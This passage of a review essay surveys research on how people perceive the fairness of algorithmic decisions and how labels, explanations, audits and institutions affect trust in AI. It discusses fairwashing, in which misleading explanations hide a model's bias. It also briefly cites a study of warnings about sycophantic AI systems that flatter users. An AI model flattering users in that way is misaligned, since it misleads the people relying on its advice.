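Ruotong Wang and colleagues (2020) found that people thought an algorithm fairer when its decision favoured them. Starke and colleagues report that this effect appeared among less educated participants, while more educated participants gave about the same ratings whether or not the decision favoured them.

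*AI Resource Allocation* (Esch, Werner and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect more precisely in a larger experiment. It asked 929 people in Germany for their preferences in four situations: sharing out tasks at work, working-time arrangements, garden plots and kindergarten places. The researchers then told participants whether an AI system had given them what they asked for. They had actually assigned the outcomes at random, giving each participant the preferred option in two of the four situations.

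On five-point scales, getting the preferred option raised ratings of distributive fairness by 1.44 points, procedural fairness by 0.83 and trust by 0.65. The first effect is unsurprising, because distributive fairness concerns the outcome itself, but winners also rated the process as fairer than losers did, even though both had gone through the same one. The amount of explanation participants received made no difference. Participants knew that the decisions would not affect them, so the experiment can't show how large the effect would be for someone who needed a kindergarten place.

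*AI-Based Decision Making* (Esch, Fares and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, reports a study with real consequences. Lecturers in 39 university courses told their students that either the lecturer or an AI had assigned their presentation or project topics, although the same simple algorithm had made every assignment. Some lecturers also said that the process was fair, while others said nothing about it.

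The 329 students gave similar ratings in every condition. For perceived fairness, the data supported a model in which the supposed decision-maker had no effect about five times as strongly as one in which it had an effect. The result was the same for telling students that the process was fair, which did not affect their trust either. Comparing students who were told this with those who were not is close to the test that the guidelines' prediction needs, but the lecturers only said that the process was fair, and students may already have assumed that it was.

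Students who thought their own topic assignment was favourable rated the process as much fairer and trusted it more. This part of the study was not an experiment. The students judged for themselves how favourable their assignment was, so some may have been happier with their topic because they approved of the process.

### Whether a human or a machine decides

Fourteen of the studies that Starke and colleagues reviewed compared human and algorithmic decisions, and their results conflict. In one survey, 54% of respondents expected a computer to make fairer decisions, while 33% chose a human. Students judging university admissions also rated algorithms as fairer. But people rated humans as fairer in several studies of criminal justice, hiring and the division of tasks, mainly because they thought algorithms ignored context and anything hard to express in numbers. Other studies found no significant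 difference.

The type of task explains some of the conflict. Min Kyung Lee (2018) compared tasks that people think need mechanical skills with tasks they think need human skills. Participants rated human and algorithmic decisions as equally fair for mechanical tasks, but rated the algorithm as less fair for human tasks because they thought it lacked intuition and could not make subjective judgements. Rosanna Nagtegaal (2021) found a similar pattern for complexity. People thought humans were fairer for complex decisions and algorithms were fairer for simple ones, where they saw humans as subjective and biased.

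This would explain why people accept an algorithm for calculating travel expenses but not for assessing an employee's character. It doesn't explain why the studies of admissions and hiring gave opposite results, even though choosing students and choosing employees are similar tasks. Theo Araujo and colleagues (2020) also found that people considered algorithms fairer than humans for high-impact decisions in health and justice, where one might expect people to want human judgement most.

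People also disagree about which tasks are mechanical. In the 2025 experiment by Esch and colleagues, participants rated each of the four situations from 0 (entirely human) to 100 (entirely mechanical). The averages were all between 44 and 50, but individual answers varied widely. Participants who saw a task as one standard deviation more mechanical than average rated the AI's procedural fairness only 0.09 points higher. Getting their preferred option had about nine times that effect.

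Judgments of fairness also depend on who would otherwise make the decision. In a study of policing by Susan Miller and Lael Keiser, black Americans rated automated decisions as fairer than human ones only when they felt black people were poorly represented among the human decision-makers.

### When the metric and the judgement disagree

A framework that requires a fairness metric therefore can't guarantee that people will think the system is fair. The lender in the original loan example meets equalised odds exactly, but its approval rates differ by 14 points, and most of Srivastava's participants called a gap in favourable predictions discriminatory.

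Meeting a fairness metric can lower applicants' average rating of a lender's fairness. Suppose that getting a loan raises an applicant's rating of distributive fairness by 1.44 points, as in the German experiment, and that nothing else affects the rating. If a lender approves 76% of group A and 62% of group B, and makes errors at the same rate in both groups, group A's average rating would be 0.2 points higher than group B's (0.14 × 1.44). If the lender then cut group A's approvals to 62% to achieve demographic parity, the metric that most people seem to prefer, group A's average rating would fall by 0.2 points and group B's would not change.

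People may also think well of a system with a larger gap between groups if it approves most of them. A lender that approved 98% of group A and 80% of group B would have a larger gap than the original lender, but most applicants in both groups would get their loans.

Srivastava and colleagues argue that the most appropriate fairness metric for a setting is the one that reflects people's idea of fairness there. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects that this assumes people are good judges of what is actually fair. A majority might prefer a rule that harms a minority. Requiring the metric the public prefers would also be difficult in practice, because that preference changes with the setting, the way researchers present the figures and the reasons they give for a gap.

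Saxena and colleagues propose treating public attitudes as one contribution to a discussion between technologists and ethicists. An organisation could then use surveys to learn which decisions people are likely to resent, though the surveys would not settle whether the resentment is justified. Starke and colleagues warn that following popular opinion alone might backfire, since people may oppose the use of race or sex in a model until they learn that it can help minorities.

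### Participation and the right to contest

Supporters of fairness requirements can reply that a system need not rely on a metric alone to be seen as fair. If people can take part in a decision or challenge it, they may think it fair even when they dislike the result. Lindermayr and colleagues want design guidelines to cover how people can contest decisions as well as which formal properties a system should have. They have no data yet, so evidence for this reply has to come from other work.

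The most direct evidence is a 2019 study by Lee and colleagues, which Starke and colleagues describe. Participants who could overrule an algorithm by adjusting its allocation of resources thought it was fairer. They may have valued the control itself, or they may just have preferred the allocation they ended up with. Most organisations also couldn't give people this much control. A bank, for example, can't let refused applicants approve their own loans.

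Weaker forms of human involvement have had mixed results. David Newman and colleagues (2020) found that human oversight made algorithmic personnel decisions seem fairer, though still less fair than decisions made by humans alone. In Nagtegaal's study, people thought complex decisions were fairest when a human and an algorithm made them together. But when Wang and colleagues varied how much humans took part in developing and running an algorithm, perceived fairness did not change significantly.

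Who intervenes in an algorithmic decision may matter more than whether a procedure for intervention exists. Yurrita and colleagues varied several features of human intervention in a study of 223 people. Only the decision-maker's profile affected that person's perceived ability, benevolence and integrity, and it influenced perceived fairness through ability and integrity. The usual model of trust includes both qualities, so people may judge a decision fair partly because they already trust whoever is responsible for it. A lender that opens an appeals desk might therefore gain little if applicants doubt the competence or honesty of the staff who run it.

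## Whether people notice bias, and what labels and explanations do to trust

People often fail to notice that a system is biased unless someone tells them. A sign of fairness, such as a label, an explanation or a picture of diverse training data, can raise their trust even when the system is no fairer. The communication researchers Cheng Chen and S. Shyam Sundar have studied both problems in three papers, using a mock AI system that classifies emotions in photographs of faces.

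### Bias in the training data

If the happy faces in a model's training data are white and the sad ones are Black, the model may learn to treat race as a sign of emotion. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), by Chen and Sundar with Eunchae Jang, used three online experiments with 769 people in total to test whether people without technical training would notice this.

Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes three experiments that used images of happy and sad faces. In the first, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad ones mostly Black. The second used samples that left out racial groups, for example by showing only white faces for both emotions. For the third, the researchers recruited equal numbers of Black and white participants and showed each person one of five samples: happy white and sad Black faces, the reverse, only white faces,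 only Black faces, or a sample in which race and emotion were unrelated. Participants then said whether the system treated every racial group equally.

Most participants noticed no bias. In Elon University's *Chris Chen advances AI communication research with new publications*, Chen says that people judged a sample in which the happy faces were white and the unhappy faces were Black to be just as biased as a balanced one. Seeing the images therefore did almost nothing to help them detect bias, although the pattern was visible.

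Black participants were more likely than white ones to see a problem, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black. People seem to notice bias more readily when it reflects badly on their own group. A company that shows its training data to a mostly white panel could conclude that nobody objects to the data.

Participants relied on the system's results instead of its training data, and called it biased once they saw it misread Black faces and classify white ones correctly. That is a sensible way to judge a system, but it means people discover bias only after the system has made mistakes about someone. Outside an experiment, they also rarely see the results for two groups side by side.

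### Diversity as a sign of fairness

People who can't see bias in training data may still respond to signs of diversity. In *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024), Chen and Sundar report an experiment with 597 people. The summary on Chen's website, apparently of an earlier version, says that they varied four things independently:

- whether participants saw signs of racial diversity in the training data
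- whether they saw signs of racial diversity among the labellers, the people who tag each training image with the right answer
- whether the system then performed with racial bias
- whether it asked participants for feedback

Either sign of diversity led people to expect more fairness, and this expectation was associated with higher trust. Chen and Sundar attribute this to a rule of thumb called the representativeness heuristic: people assume that diverse data or diverse staff will produce a fair system. The assumption is often reasonable, but a system trained on diverse faces can still work badly on some of them.

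The researchers wanted to know whether signs of diversity could make people overlook biased results, and the signs probably can, at least in part. In their 2023 paper, Chen and Sundar cite earlier work by Chen on the same signs, most likely this experiment, which was her dissertation. They report that people who expected the system to be fair could trust it more even after seeing it perform with bias. The biased results could still have lowered everyone's trust, while leaving those who had seen signs of diversity more trusting than the rest.

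Asking users for feedback worked less well. It gave them a greater sense of control, which was associated with more willingness to rely on the system. But according to Elon University's *Chris Chen explores how racial diversity cues and user feedback shape trust*, it did not significantly change their willingness to rely on a biased system. When the system was unbiased, asking for feedback made people less inclined to use it, especially white participants, who took the request as a sign that the system was less useful.

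### Well-labelled data and biased results

Sundar told Penn State that much of the concern about trust in AI should be about its training data. In *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, Chen and Sundar (2023) tested what happens when people see that the data are accurate. They told 430 Americans that volunteers had labelled the system's training images. Half saw a sample with every label correct, and half saw one with every second label wrong. Participants then rated how credible the data were.

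Next, some participants saw the system classify four faces, two white and two Black. In the unbiased version, it got all four right. In the biased version, it got only the white faces right. The remaining participants saw no results. Everyone then rated three kinds of trust on seven-point scales: cognitive trust (whether the system seemed competent and reliable), affective trust (an emotional bond with it) and behavioural trust (willingness to act on its output).

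Accurate labels made the data seem more credible by about three points, and people who found the data more credible trusted the system more. The table shows how many points of trust this increase in credibility accounted for among participants who watched someone else label the images. The pattern was similar among those who labelled some images themselves.

| Results that participants saw | Cognitive trust | Affective trust | Behavioural trust |
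|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 1.60 | 2.32 |
| Unbiased | 0.66 | 1.29 | 1.78 |
| Biased | 0.04 (not significant) | 1.08 | 1.39 |

Biased results eliminated the gain in cognitive trust, but people who thought the data were credible still felt warmer toward the biased system and were still more willing to follow it. Chen and Sundar worry that this could lead people to rely on a system despite obvious errors. The abstract's statement that credible data raise trust "but not when the system shows bias" is true only of cognitive trust.

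Participants may have lost cognitive trust in the biased system only because it was inaccurate. It was wrong half the time, while the unbiased one made no mistakes. The robo-adviser experiment had a similar problem. The trust measure is also unusual because only five negatively worded statements about competence remained after the researchers dropped items that did not fit. The score therefore reflects how little people suspected the system rather than how much they believed in it. The researchers assigned the labels at random but not people's opinions of the data, so the link between those opinions and trust could partly reflect a general liking for the system.

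Seeing the system fail on every Black face did not convince all participants that it was racially biased. Those who saw this result rated its racial bias at 4.07 on average, barely above the middle of the seven-point scale, compared with 1.70 among those who saw unbiased results. They had some reason for doubt, because if a system makes two mistakes at random on four faces, two of them Black, both mistakes will fall on the Black faces one time in six.

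### Certification labels

Few people will ever inspect training data, but a label can show that an expert has checked the system, as an organic label does for food. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) tested such a label in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* with 302 people in Switzerland, a sample that matched the population in age and sex. Each participant chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison), and rated their trust in both from 0 to 100. After learning about the label, they rated the same systems again, with the label.

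| | Trust without label | Trust with label | Willingness to use without label | Willingness to use with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | 71.5 | 76.2 |

Trust rose by nine points for high-stakes uses and nearly seven for low-stakes ones. Both gains are a little under 0.3 standard deviations of the original ratings, about the size of the drop when Schiff and colleagues told people that a government algorithm was biased. (The published effect sizes for trust are larger, at about 0.5, because they divide by the spread of the changes rather than the spread of the ratings.)

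The design probably exaggerates the effect. Everyone rated the systems before and after hearing about the label, so participants could easily guess what the researchers expected. No comparison group rated the systems twice without hearing about the label. The foundation that created the label also helped pay for the sample, although it had no part in the research.

The label is a real one, the Swiss Digital Trust Label, whose 35 criteria cover security, data protection, reliability and "fair user interaction", which means equal treatment of users, without price or service discrimination based on their data. Survey participants rated fair user interaction 81 out of 100 for importance, behind security and data protection but ahead of reliability. However, of 12 people whom the researchers interviewed separately, only two said that the criteria for fair user interaction matched what they had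 expected, compared with 11 for security. If the survey participants were similar, many gave the label credit for a kind of fairness that it did not certify.

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, compared separate groups of people, which is a better test. In their first experiment, 128 people imagined applying for a job through a fictional AI system called MyJob. Those who read that it had a label for trustworthy AI gave it about 0.95 points more cognitive trust and 0.84 points more affective trust on a seven-point scale. The second experiment, with 232 people, added a longer label that listed the European expert group's seven requirements, including "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness". It raised cognitive trust by 0.55 points more than the simple label did, and affective trust by 0.41 points more.

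This comes close to testing the guidelines' claim, since people trusted a system more after reading that it met the expert group's requirements. But fairness was only one of the seven, so the extra trust could have come from the privacy or safety requirements, or just from a longer and more official-looking label. No experiment described here compared two labels that differed only in whether they mentioned fairness.

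The first two experiments used volunteers recruited through social media. The third used 846 people who roughly matched the British population, and the same long label had a much smaller effect. In low-stakes scenarios it raised cognitive trust by 0.77 points, compared with 2.63 in the second experiment, and the effect was not significantly different when the stakes were high. Even 0.77 may overstate the label's own effect, because the comparison group read that the system "has not received a certification label". That statement could have lowered the group's trust by making it sound as if the system had failed a test.

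After seeing a labelled system, people also trusted an unlabelled one less. Labels could therefore hurt a small developer whose system is fair but who cannot afford an audit.

Other research casts doubt on whether labels generally raise trust. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which seals generally had no effect on trust in AI systems. Trust rose only among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. OwnYourAI's *Explained or Certified?*, a vendor's summary of an experiment with 436 people, also reports no effect on trust, though a vendor's summary is weak evidence by itself.

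Who issues a label may explain part of the conflict. De Almeida and colleagues gave participants several reasons to respect the label by telling them that a specialised foundation had awarded it after experts checked the system against criteria from a European Commission group. In the Swiss survey, 49% of participants wanted the government to award labels, 37% wanted a non-governmental organisation, and only 5% wanted a company. This fits the view that trust in AI depends largely on trust in institutions. A label may transfer trust from its issuer to the system, so it may do little for people who distrust the issuer.

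Labels may also affect people's stated views more than their behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings that an AI system was sycophantic, meaning it tended to flatter users and agree with them. The warnings lowered trust in its morals by less than 0.2 standard deviations and trust in its performance by about 0.1, but had little effect on how much its advice influenced people. Warnings about flattery differ from certificates of fairness, but the Swiss and Portuguese researchers measured only ratings of hypothetical systems, and nobody in their experiments had to hand over data or accept a decision.

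### What explanations do to trust

Explanations are another way to make a system seem trustworthy, and researchers have studied their effect on trust far more than the effect of fairness. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined the results of 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, which would mean that explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. They call the correlation "moderate" in their abstract, but it is weak by the scale they use in the paper.

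The results also varied a lot between studies. Based on the published figures, the true correlation in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.4. It is also unclear how comparable the studies were, since Atf and Lewis say 30 of the 90 measured trust by qualitative methods such as interviews.

In Schiff and colleagues' experiment, reading about bias had an effect of about 0.12 on the same scale as the 90-study average for explainability, so bias seems to matter about as little as explainability, or less. Fairness has no clear equivalent of that average. The review by Starke and colleagues describes results on perceived fairness but does not combine them into a single estimate of how much perceived fairness affects trust.

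Explanations can increase trust when they shouldn't. Atf and Lewis describe a study by Jackie Ayoub and colleagues in which explanations of a model's predictions raised trust more for false claims than for true ones. They also describe a study in which residents of a Viennese district helped design an app that estimated their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the explanations of how the app worked, but trusted it mainly because researchers had made it rather than a company.

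In a 2022 follow-up to their study of automated loan decisions, Jakob Schoeffer and colleagues gave some participants the same explanations as others, plus additional ones, without changing the decisions. The amount of information affected how adequately informed people felt, and those who rated this informational fairness higher also found the system more trustworthy. An explanation can therefore make a system seem fairer even when it approves the same people.

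Their 2024 experiment, with Maria De-Arteaga, tested whether explanations help people correct a biased system. Participants predicted people's occupations from short biographies. An AI system recommended an occupation and explained its choice by highlighting the words it had used. When those words were irrelevant to the job but obviously linked to gender, participants thought the system less fair and overrode more recommendations that fitted gender stereotypes. When the words seemed relevant to the job, participants tended to follow the system, even when it made stereotyped mistakes.

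The explanations did not help participants tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Participants judged the system by the words it appeared to use, so an explanation that avoided suspicious words could keep people from overruling a biased system.

### Fairwashing

A company could exploit this. Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues (2019) call it "fairwashing" to promote the false impression that a model respects ethical values. They showed how to do it with a common kind of explanation, a short list of simple rules that imitates a complicated model. Many lists can imitate the same model almost equally well, so they wrote a program that searches for one that looks fair. On real datasets, they found lists that closely matched an unfair model while appearing much less unfair.

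The loan example shows why this is possible. The lender approves 760 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 620 of 1,000 in group B. Suppose its explanation matches every decision except 140 refusals in group B, which the explanation's rules would have approved. The explanation then matches 93% of the 2,000 decisions, but it approves 76% of both groups, which hides the actual gap of 14 percentage points. If group B made up only a tenth of all applicants, an explanation could hide the same gap and still match 98.6% of decisions. Real rules would rarely fit so neatly, but the calculation shows that a gap is easier to hide when the group with the lower approval rate is smaller.

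Explanations of this kind can mislead experts too. Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani (2020) built a bail model that used race and gender, then showed different explanations of the model to people with knowledge of the field. Participants were much more willing to trust the model when the explanation left out race and gender and mentioned acceptable factors instead.

Atf and Lewis draw on a distinction between "trust enforcement", which means trying to produce trust by showing people selected information, and "trust empowerment", which means giving them all the relevant information and letting them decide. Fairwashing is an extreme case of trust enforcement, but a company could also practise it without lying, for example by publishing a true statement about its diverse training data and saying nothing about its error rates.

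### Whether audits can connect the label to the fact

A rise in trust therefore doesn't prove that a system meets a fairness requirement. Chen and Sundar showed people the same signs of diversity whether the system later performed fairly or not. De Almeida and colleagues raised trust in a hiring system that did not exist. A lender could raise its trust scores by adding a badge without changing its model, and a regulator that used those scores to check fairness would be misled.

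A supporter of labels can reply that this is a reason to audit them. A label is evidence about a system only if the company had to pass an independent test to get it. If people then relied on accurate labels, their trust would be warranted even though they had never examined the system.

Even an imperfect audit can make a fairness label worth trusting. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 lending systems meet a stated fairness metric. If any lender can display a badge, a system with one still has a 60% chance of being fair. Now suppose that every lender must take an audit that passes 90% of the fair systems and 20% of the unfair ones. It would label 540 fair systems and 80 unfair ones, so a labelled system would have an 87% chance of being fair, compared with 16% for an unlabelled one.

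If the scheme is voluntary, a missing label is weaker evidence of unfairness. If only 30% of lenders apply, regardless of whether their systems are fair, a labelled system still has an 87% chance of being fair. But an unlabelled system has a 54% chance, only slightly below the original 60%, because most unlabelled systems never took the test. Scharowski and colleagues likewise write that labels signal trustworthiness better than untrustworthiness. The loss of trust in unlabelled systems that de Almeida and colleagues found would then be mostly a mistake.

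The Swiss label shows what an audit might involve. A company applies, outside auditors check its product against the 35 criteria, and a separate committee of experts reviews their report. The company has to fix any problems before it gets the label. The label lasts three years, with two further audits. Even so, some interviewees warned that a label without figures on the system's accuracy could lead to "blind trust".

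The CE mark, which is the mark Europeans are most likely to see on high-risk AI, is weaker evidence. The AI Act requires providers to put this mark, familiar from toys and appliances, on high-risk systems. Providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own products, so the mark on those systems will show only that the company says it has complied. Scharowski and colleagues also point out that some products already carry the CE mark without meeting EU standards.

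Independent auditors would still have to state which kind of fairness they had tested, because applicants could take a label for equalised odds as a promise of equal approval rates. Scharowski and colleagues suggest that auditors talk to the public when they set their criteria, so that the label means what people think it means. Auditors could also print each group's approval rates beside the label, although some applicants would trust the lender less after reading them.

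## How much fairness counts beside accuracy, benefit and institutions

Most of the experiments described so far changed how fair a system was, or what people knew about its fairness, and kept everything else the same. Such experiments can show that fairness matters, but not how much compared with accuracy, privacy or who runs the system. Asking people directly doesn't help much, because most call every good quality important. Researchers have instead asked people to rate systems that are good in some ways and bad in others, or have used large surveys to see which attitudes correlate with trust.

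### Seven principles at once

In a conjoint experiment, participants rate whole products that differ on the same list of features, and researchers use the ratings to work out how much each feature is worth, which they call its part-worth. If someone rates a fair, accurate lending system 5 and an equally fair but inaccurate one 4, accuracy is worth one point to that person.

In *AI-Ethics by Design*, Kieslich, Keller and Starke (2021) asked 1,099 Germans to rate AI systems that detect tax fraud. Each system appeared on a card listing seven principles from the guidelines that Jobin and colleagues had reviewed, with a tick if the system met the principle and a cross if it didn't. Fairness meant that the system did not systematically disadvantage any person or group. Each participant rated eight of the 128 possible combinations on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows how many points each principle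 added on average.

| Principle | Points added | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability (the tax authority is liable for false accusations) | 0.80 | 19% |
| Fairness | 0.66 | 15% |
| Privacy | 0.66 | 15% |
| Security | 0.66 | 15% |
| Accuracy (almost no errors) | 0.64 | 15% |
| Explainability | 0.57 | 13% |
| Machine autonomy (no human supervision) | 0.32 | 7% |

Fairness counted about as much as accuracy and only slightly more than the average for the seven principles, which is 14% of the total. This is some evidence that people don't care mainly about whether a system works. But participants rated how much they liked each system, not how much they trusted it, and someone can approve of a tax authority's software without trusting the tax authority.

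The researchers left out 104 people who gave all eight cards the same rating. Including them would lower the score for fairness to about 0.60, though its share of the total would stay the same.

The design may also make the principles look more alike than they are. Eight ratings per person are just enough to calculate seven part-worths and a starting value, so none are left to test whether the values simply add up. The ratings suggest that for many people they don't. Kieslich and colleagues sorted participants into five groups, and the largest, the "Ethically Concerned" (31%), gave one card an average rating of 6.34 and every other card between 1.91 and 2.28. The published averages imply that the highly rated card was the one with all seven principles ticked.

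These people may value all seven principles equally, as the researchers conclude, or they may reject any system with a red cross. If people give the flawless card a bonus, this design adds a quarter of it to every part-worth. That could be why people on average seemed to want a system without human supervision, since the flawless card also had a tick for having no supervision.

Two of the smaller groups had clearer priorities. The "Fairness Concerned" (15%) cared most about fairness, accuracy and accountability, and hardly at all about privacy or security. The "Safety Concerned" (15%) put privacy, security and accountability well ahead of fairness. Another 24% were "Indifferent", and their ratings changed little whatever the card showed.

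Ticks and crosses also can't show the size of a gap. A bank might have to choose between a model that is right 90% of the time with a 14-point gap in approval rates and one that is right 88% of the time with no gap. The German results don't show which the public would prefer, because they compare systematic disadvantage with none, and a nearly perfect system with one that makes an unstated number of errors.

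### When one quality costs another

People may say they value a quality and still give it up to get another. Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues (2022) ran seven studies with 2,475 people on interpretability, or how well people can understand an AI system's decisions. Participants valued interpretability, especially when the stakes were high or the system was distributing something scarce. But in these same situations, they prioritized accuracy when a more interpretable system was less accurate.

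The studies did not test how people trade off fairness against accuracy. People might defend fairness more firmly than interpretability, because discrimination harms someone directly. They might also give up fairness more readily if the harm fell on a group they didn't belong to.

The ranking can also depend on what researchers measure. Kieslich and colleagues describe two studies by Donghee Shin and co-authors that compared fairness, transparency and accountability. Fairness was most strongly linked to people's satisfaction with algorithms, and transparency to their trust. Both studies rely on correlations between questionnaire answers, so neither shows that improving the top-ranked quality would have the largest effect.

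Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, asked 488 Germans to read a story and write down whatever risks and benefits they saw. In the story, a tenant and a landlord each consult an AI tool about their rights. When they can't agree, they go to court, where another AI tool mediates without a human judge.

The risk people mentioned most often, for both legal advice and mediation, was that the AI would make mistakes. The lack of a human element came third for advice and second for mediation. Some people hoped AI would be more neutral than humans, but they mentioned this less often than saving time and money. Without prompting, people thought first about accuracy and practical benefits. A dispute over rent may make people think about discrimination less readily than a story about hiring or policing would.

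The same study nevertheless found that perceived fairness predicted how strongly people agreed that the benefits of legal AI outweighed the risks better than anything else it measured. Participants who perceived AI as one standard deviation fairer scored 0.23 standard deviations higher on this question for advice and 0.26 higher for mediation. How much people knew about AI and how often they used it had no significant effect. All the predictors together explained only 11% of the variation in the answers.

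This result is hard to interpret because one of the three statements in the fairness scale was "Recommendations made by AI systems are trustworthy". The scale therefore partly measured trust, so it would probably have predicted a favourable view of AI even if people cared little about fairness.

### Whether institutions explain more

The largest survey on the subject is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Of the more than 48,000 people surveyed in 47 countries, 54% were wary of trusting AI. Trust was lower in advanced economies (39%) than in emerging ones (57%).

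Trust was much less common than use or acceptance. Two-thirds of people used AI regularly and 72% accepted its use, so many people must accept AI without trusting it. People had more confidence in AI's technical ability than in its safety, security or ethical use. Gillespie and colleagues think this helps explain why people use AI for its benefits while worrying about its wider effects.

To find out what drives trust, the same team built a statistical model from an earlier survey of 17 countries, published in 2023. University of Queensland's *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* describes four "pathways" in that model:

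- institutional: laws and safeguards that make AI safe, and confidence in the governments and companies that develop, use and govern it
- motivational: the benefits people expect
- uncertainty reduction: concerns about risks, and what organisations do about them
- knowledge: how well people understand AI and how able they feel to use digital technology

The institutional pathway had the strongest influence on trust, followed by the motivational one. This supports the view that people trust AI mainly because of the institutions behind it and the benefits it gives them.

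Fairness has no pathway of its own. Worry about bias fits under uncertainty reduction, as one risk among many. Fairness could also affect trust through the institutional pathway if people judge institutions partly by how fairly they behave, as Tyler's Chicago interviews suggest.

A model that treats institutions and fairness as separate drivers can therefore understate the importance of fairness. Suppose that fair treatment raises confidence in an institution by 0.5 standard deviations, and that each standard deviation of confidence raises trust by 0.6. Suppose fairness also raises trust directly by 0.05. Its full effect is then

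0.05 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35

In the model, the direct effect would be 0.6 for confidence and 0.05 for fairness. Fairness would look one-twelfth as important as confidence, although its full effect is more than half as large.

The institutional pathway may also look stronger than it is because of how the team measured it. Being confident that companies will develop and use AI well is close to trusting AI, so people's answers on the two would tend to agree even if neither caused the other. The survey also questioned people only once, so trust in AI might just as well raise confidence in the companies that make it.

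Differences between richer and poorer countries give the institutional view some further support. In the 2025 survey, 71% of employees in emerging economies thought their organisation had enough safeguards for responsible AI use, compared with 55% in advanced economies, and trust was also higher in emerging economies. But people there also used AI more and were more likely to have been trained in it, so safeguards are only one possible explanation for the higher trust. The samples also differed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than the country's population. The survey's authors report that the differences between countries remain after adjusting for age and education.

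Studies disagree on whether people's views of an institution are linked to their views of AI in that field. In the German study of legal AI, people who thought the legal system fair were no more likely than others to think that the benefits of legal AI outweighed the risks. But when Paige Nong and Jodyn Platt surveyed 2,039 American adults in 2023, people who trusted the health care system were much more likely to trust it to use AI responsibly, while knowledge of AI made no significant difference. About two-thirds of respondents had little trust that their health system would use AI responsibly.

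The difference in questions explains at least part of the disagreement. Nong and Platt asked whether people trusted an institution to use AI, which is partly a question about the institution. The German researchers asked about the benefits and risks of a technology that, in their story, replaced the judge. People who think judges are fair might see little need to replace them, while those who think judges are unfair might welcome the change, and these reactions could cancel out.

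### Trust in AI and trust in the people behind it

Americans have become more worried about AI. *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026), a Euronews article by Indrabati Lahiri, reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 9% were more excited than concerned.

Young Americans have changed their minds the most. In Pew's survey, 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, the first time a majority of this age group had said so. Gallup also found that Americans had become less positive about AI in 2026, especially young adults, who were more sceptical than before about its overall impact, its effect on jobs and how businesses use it. These results may not contradict Gillespie and colleagues' finding that younger people trust AI more, because that survey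 is older and covers many more countries, and people can worry about what AI will do to their careers while trusting the answers it gives them.

None of these results shows how much of the worry concerns bias. In Gallup's survey, the belief that AI performs worse than people did not become noticeably more common for hiring recommendations, although hiring is one of the best-known settings for algorithmic discrimination. This is weak evidence that fear of bias is not driving the change, since one might expect such fear to have worsened opinions about hiring too.

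In spring 2025, the polling company Ipsos asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries directly about bias. According to Stanford HAI, 55% trusted AI not to discriminate or show bias towards any group of people, and the same share trusted humans not to. Fewer, 48%, trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data. Across these countries, people seem no more worried about discrimination by AI than by other people, and slightly less worried about it than about what companies do with their data.

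People's opinions of AI companies can differ from their opinions of AI. Lahiri writes that surveys in Europe and the United States show distrust of the executives who promote AI as well as of the technology, and according to the article's headline, people trust AI's makers even less than AI. The pollster Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026) measures trust in AI brands mainly by asking whether they will "do the right thing". That question concerns a company's motives, so it fits the usual definition of trust between people better than a question about software does. However, someone could distrust an AI company because of its politics or its treatment of artists and still expect its chatbot to give accurate, unbiased answers.

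Trust also depends on where companies use AI. YouGov found that 19% of Americans trusted AI in financial services and 48% didn't. For health and personal care, 23% trusted it and 46% didn't, and for leisure and entertainment, 31% trusted it and 31% didn't. The figures don't show whether people distrust AI in finance because they fear it will discriminate or because they fear it will lose their money.

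Questions about regulators give different results again. In the Ipsos survey, only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest figure among the 30 countries. The average was 54%, and Singapore's figure was 81%. But in a Pew survey the same year, 44% of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI effectively and 47% didn't. The wording may not explain the whole 13-point difference, because the surveys also used different samples. But it could explain some of it, since a person could think her government capable of regulating AI but too close to the industry to do it responsibly.

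Many people in Britain seem to have this second worry. Computing's *The age of mistrust, and why it's AI's biggest problem* reports that 84% of the British public fear that the government will put its partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest when it regulates AI, and that 81% support an independent regulator. If confidence in institutions matters most, these people might trust AI more if they had a regulator they considered independent, even if no company changed its models.

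Pew also found that, across 25 countries, a median of 53% of people trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. The EU's AI Act includes duties on bias, but the ranking could instead reflect people's general opinions of the EU, the United States and China. Within the EU, trust was higher in Germany and the Netherlands than in Greece and Italy, although the Act applies in all four.

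### People who distrust the human alternative

National averages also hide differences in what people compare AI with. A patient who trusts her doctor loses something if a machine takes over the diagnosis, while one who expects doctors to treat her badly may not.

Min Kyung Lee and Katherine Rich (2021) tested this with decisions about skin cancer screening, in a study that focused on black Americans and mistrust of medicine. Participants read that either a doctor or an AI system had made the decision. People with little mistrust of medicine found the doctor fairer and more trustworthy than the AI. Those with a lot of mistrust rated the two about the same rather than preferring the AI, perhaps because they saw it as part of the same medical system.

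Two people might give AI the same low trust score, one because she prefers her doctor and the other because she distrusts everything a hospital does. Having a doctor check the AI's results might satisfy the first but probably not the second. A survey that measures only trust in AI would not distinguish between these two people.

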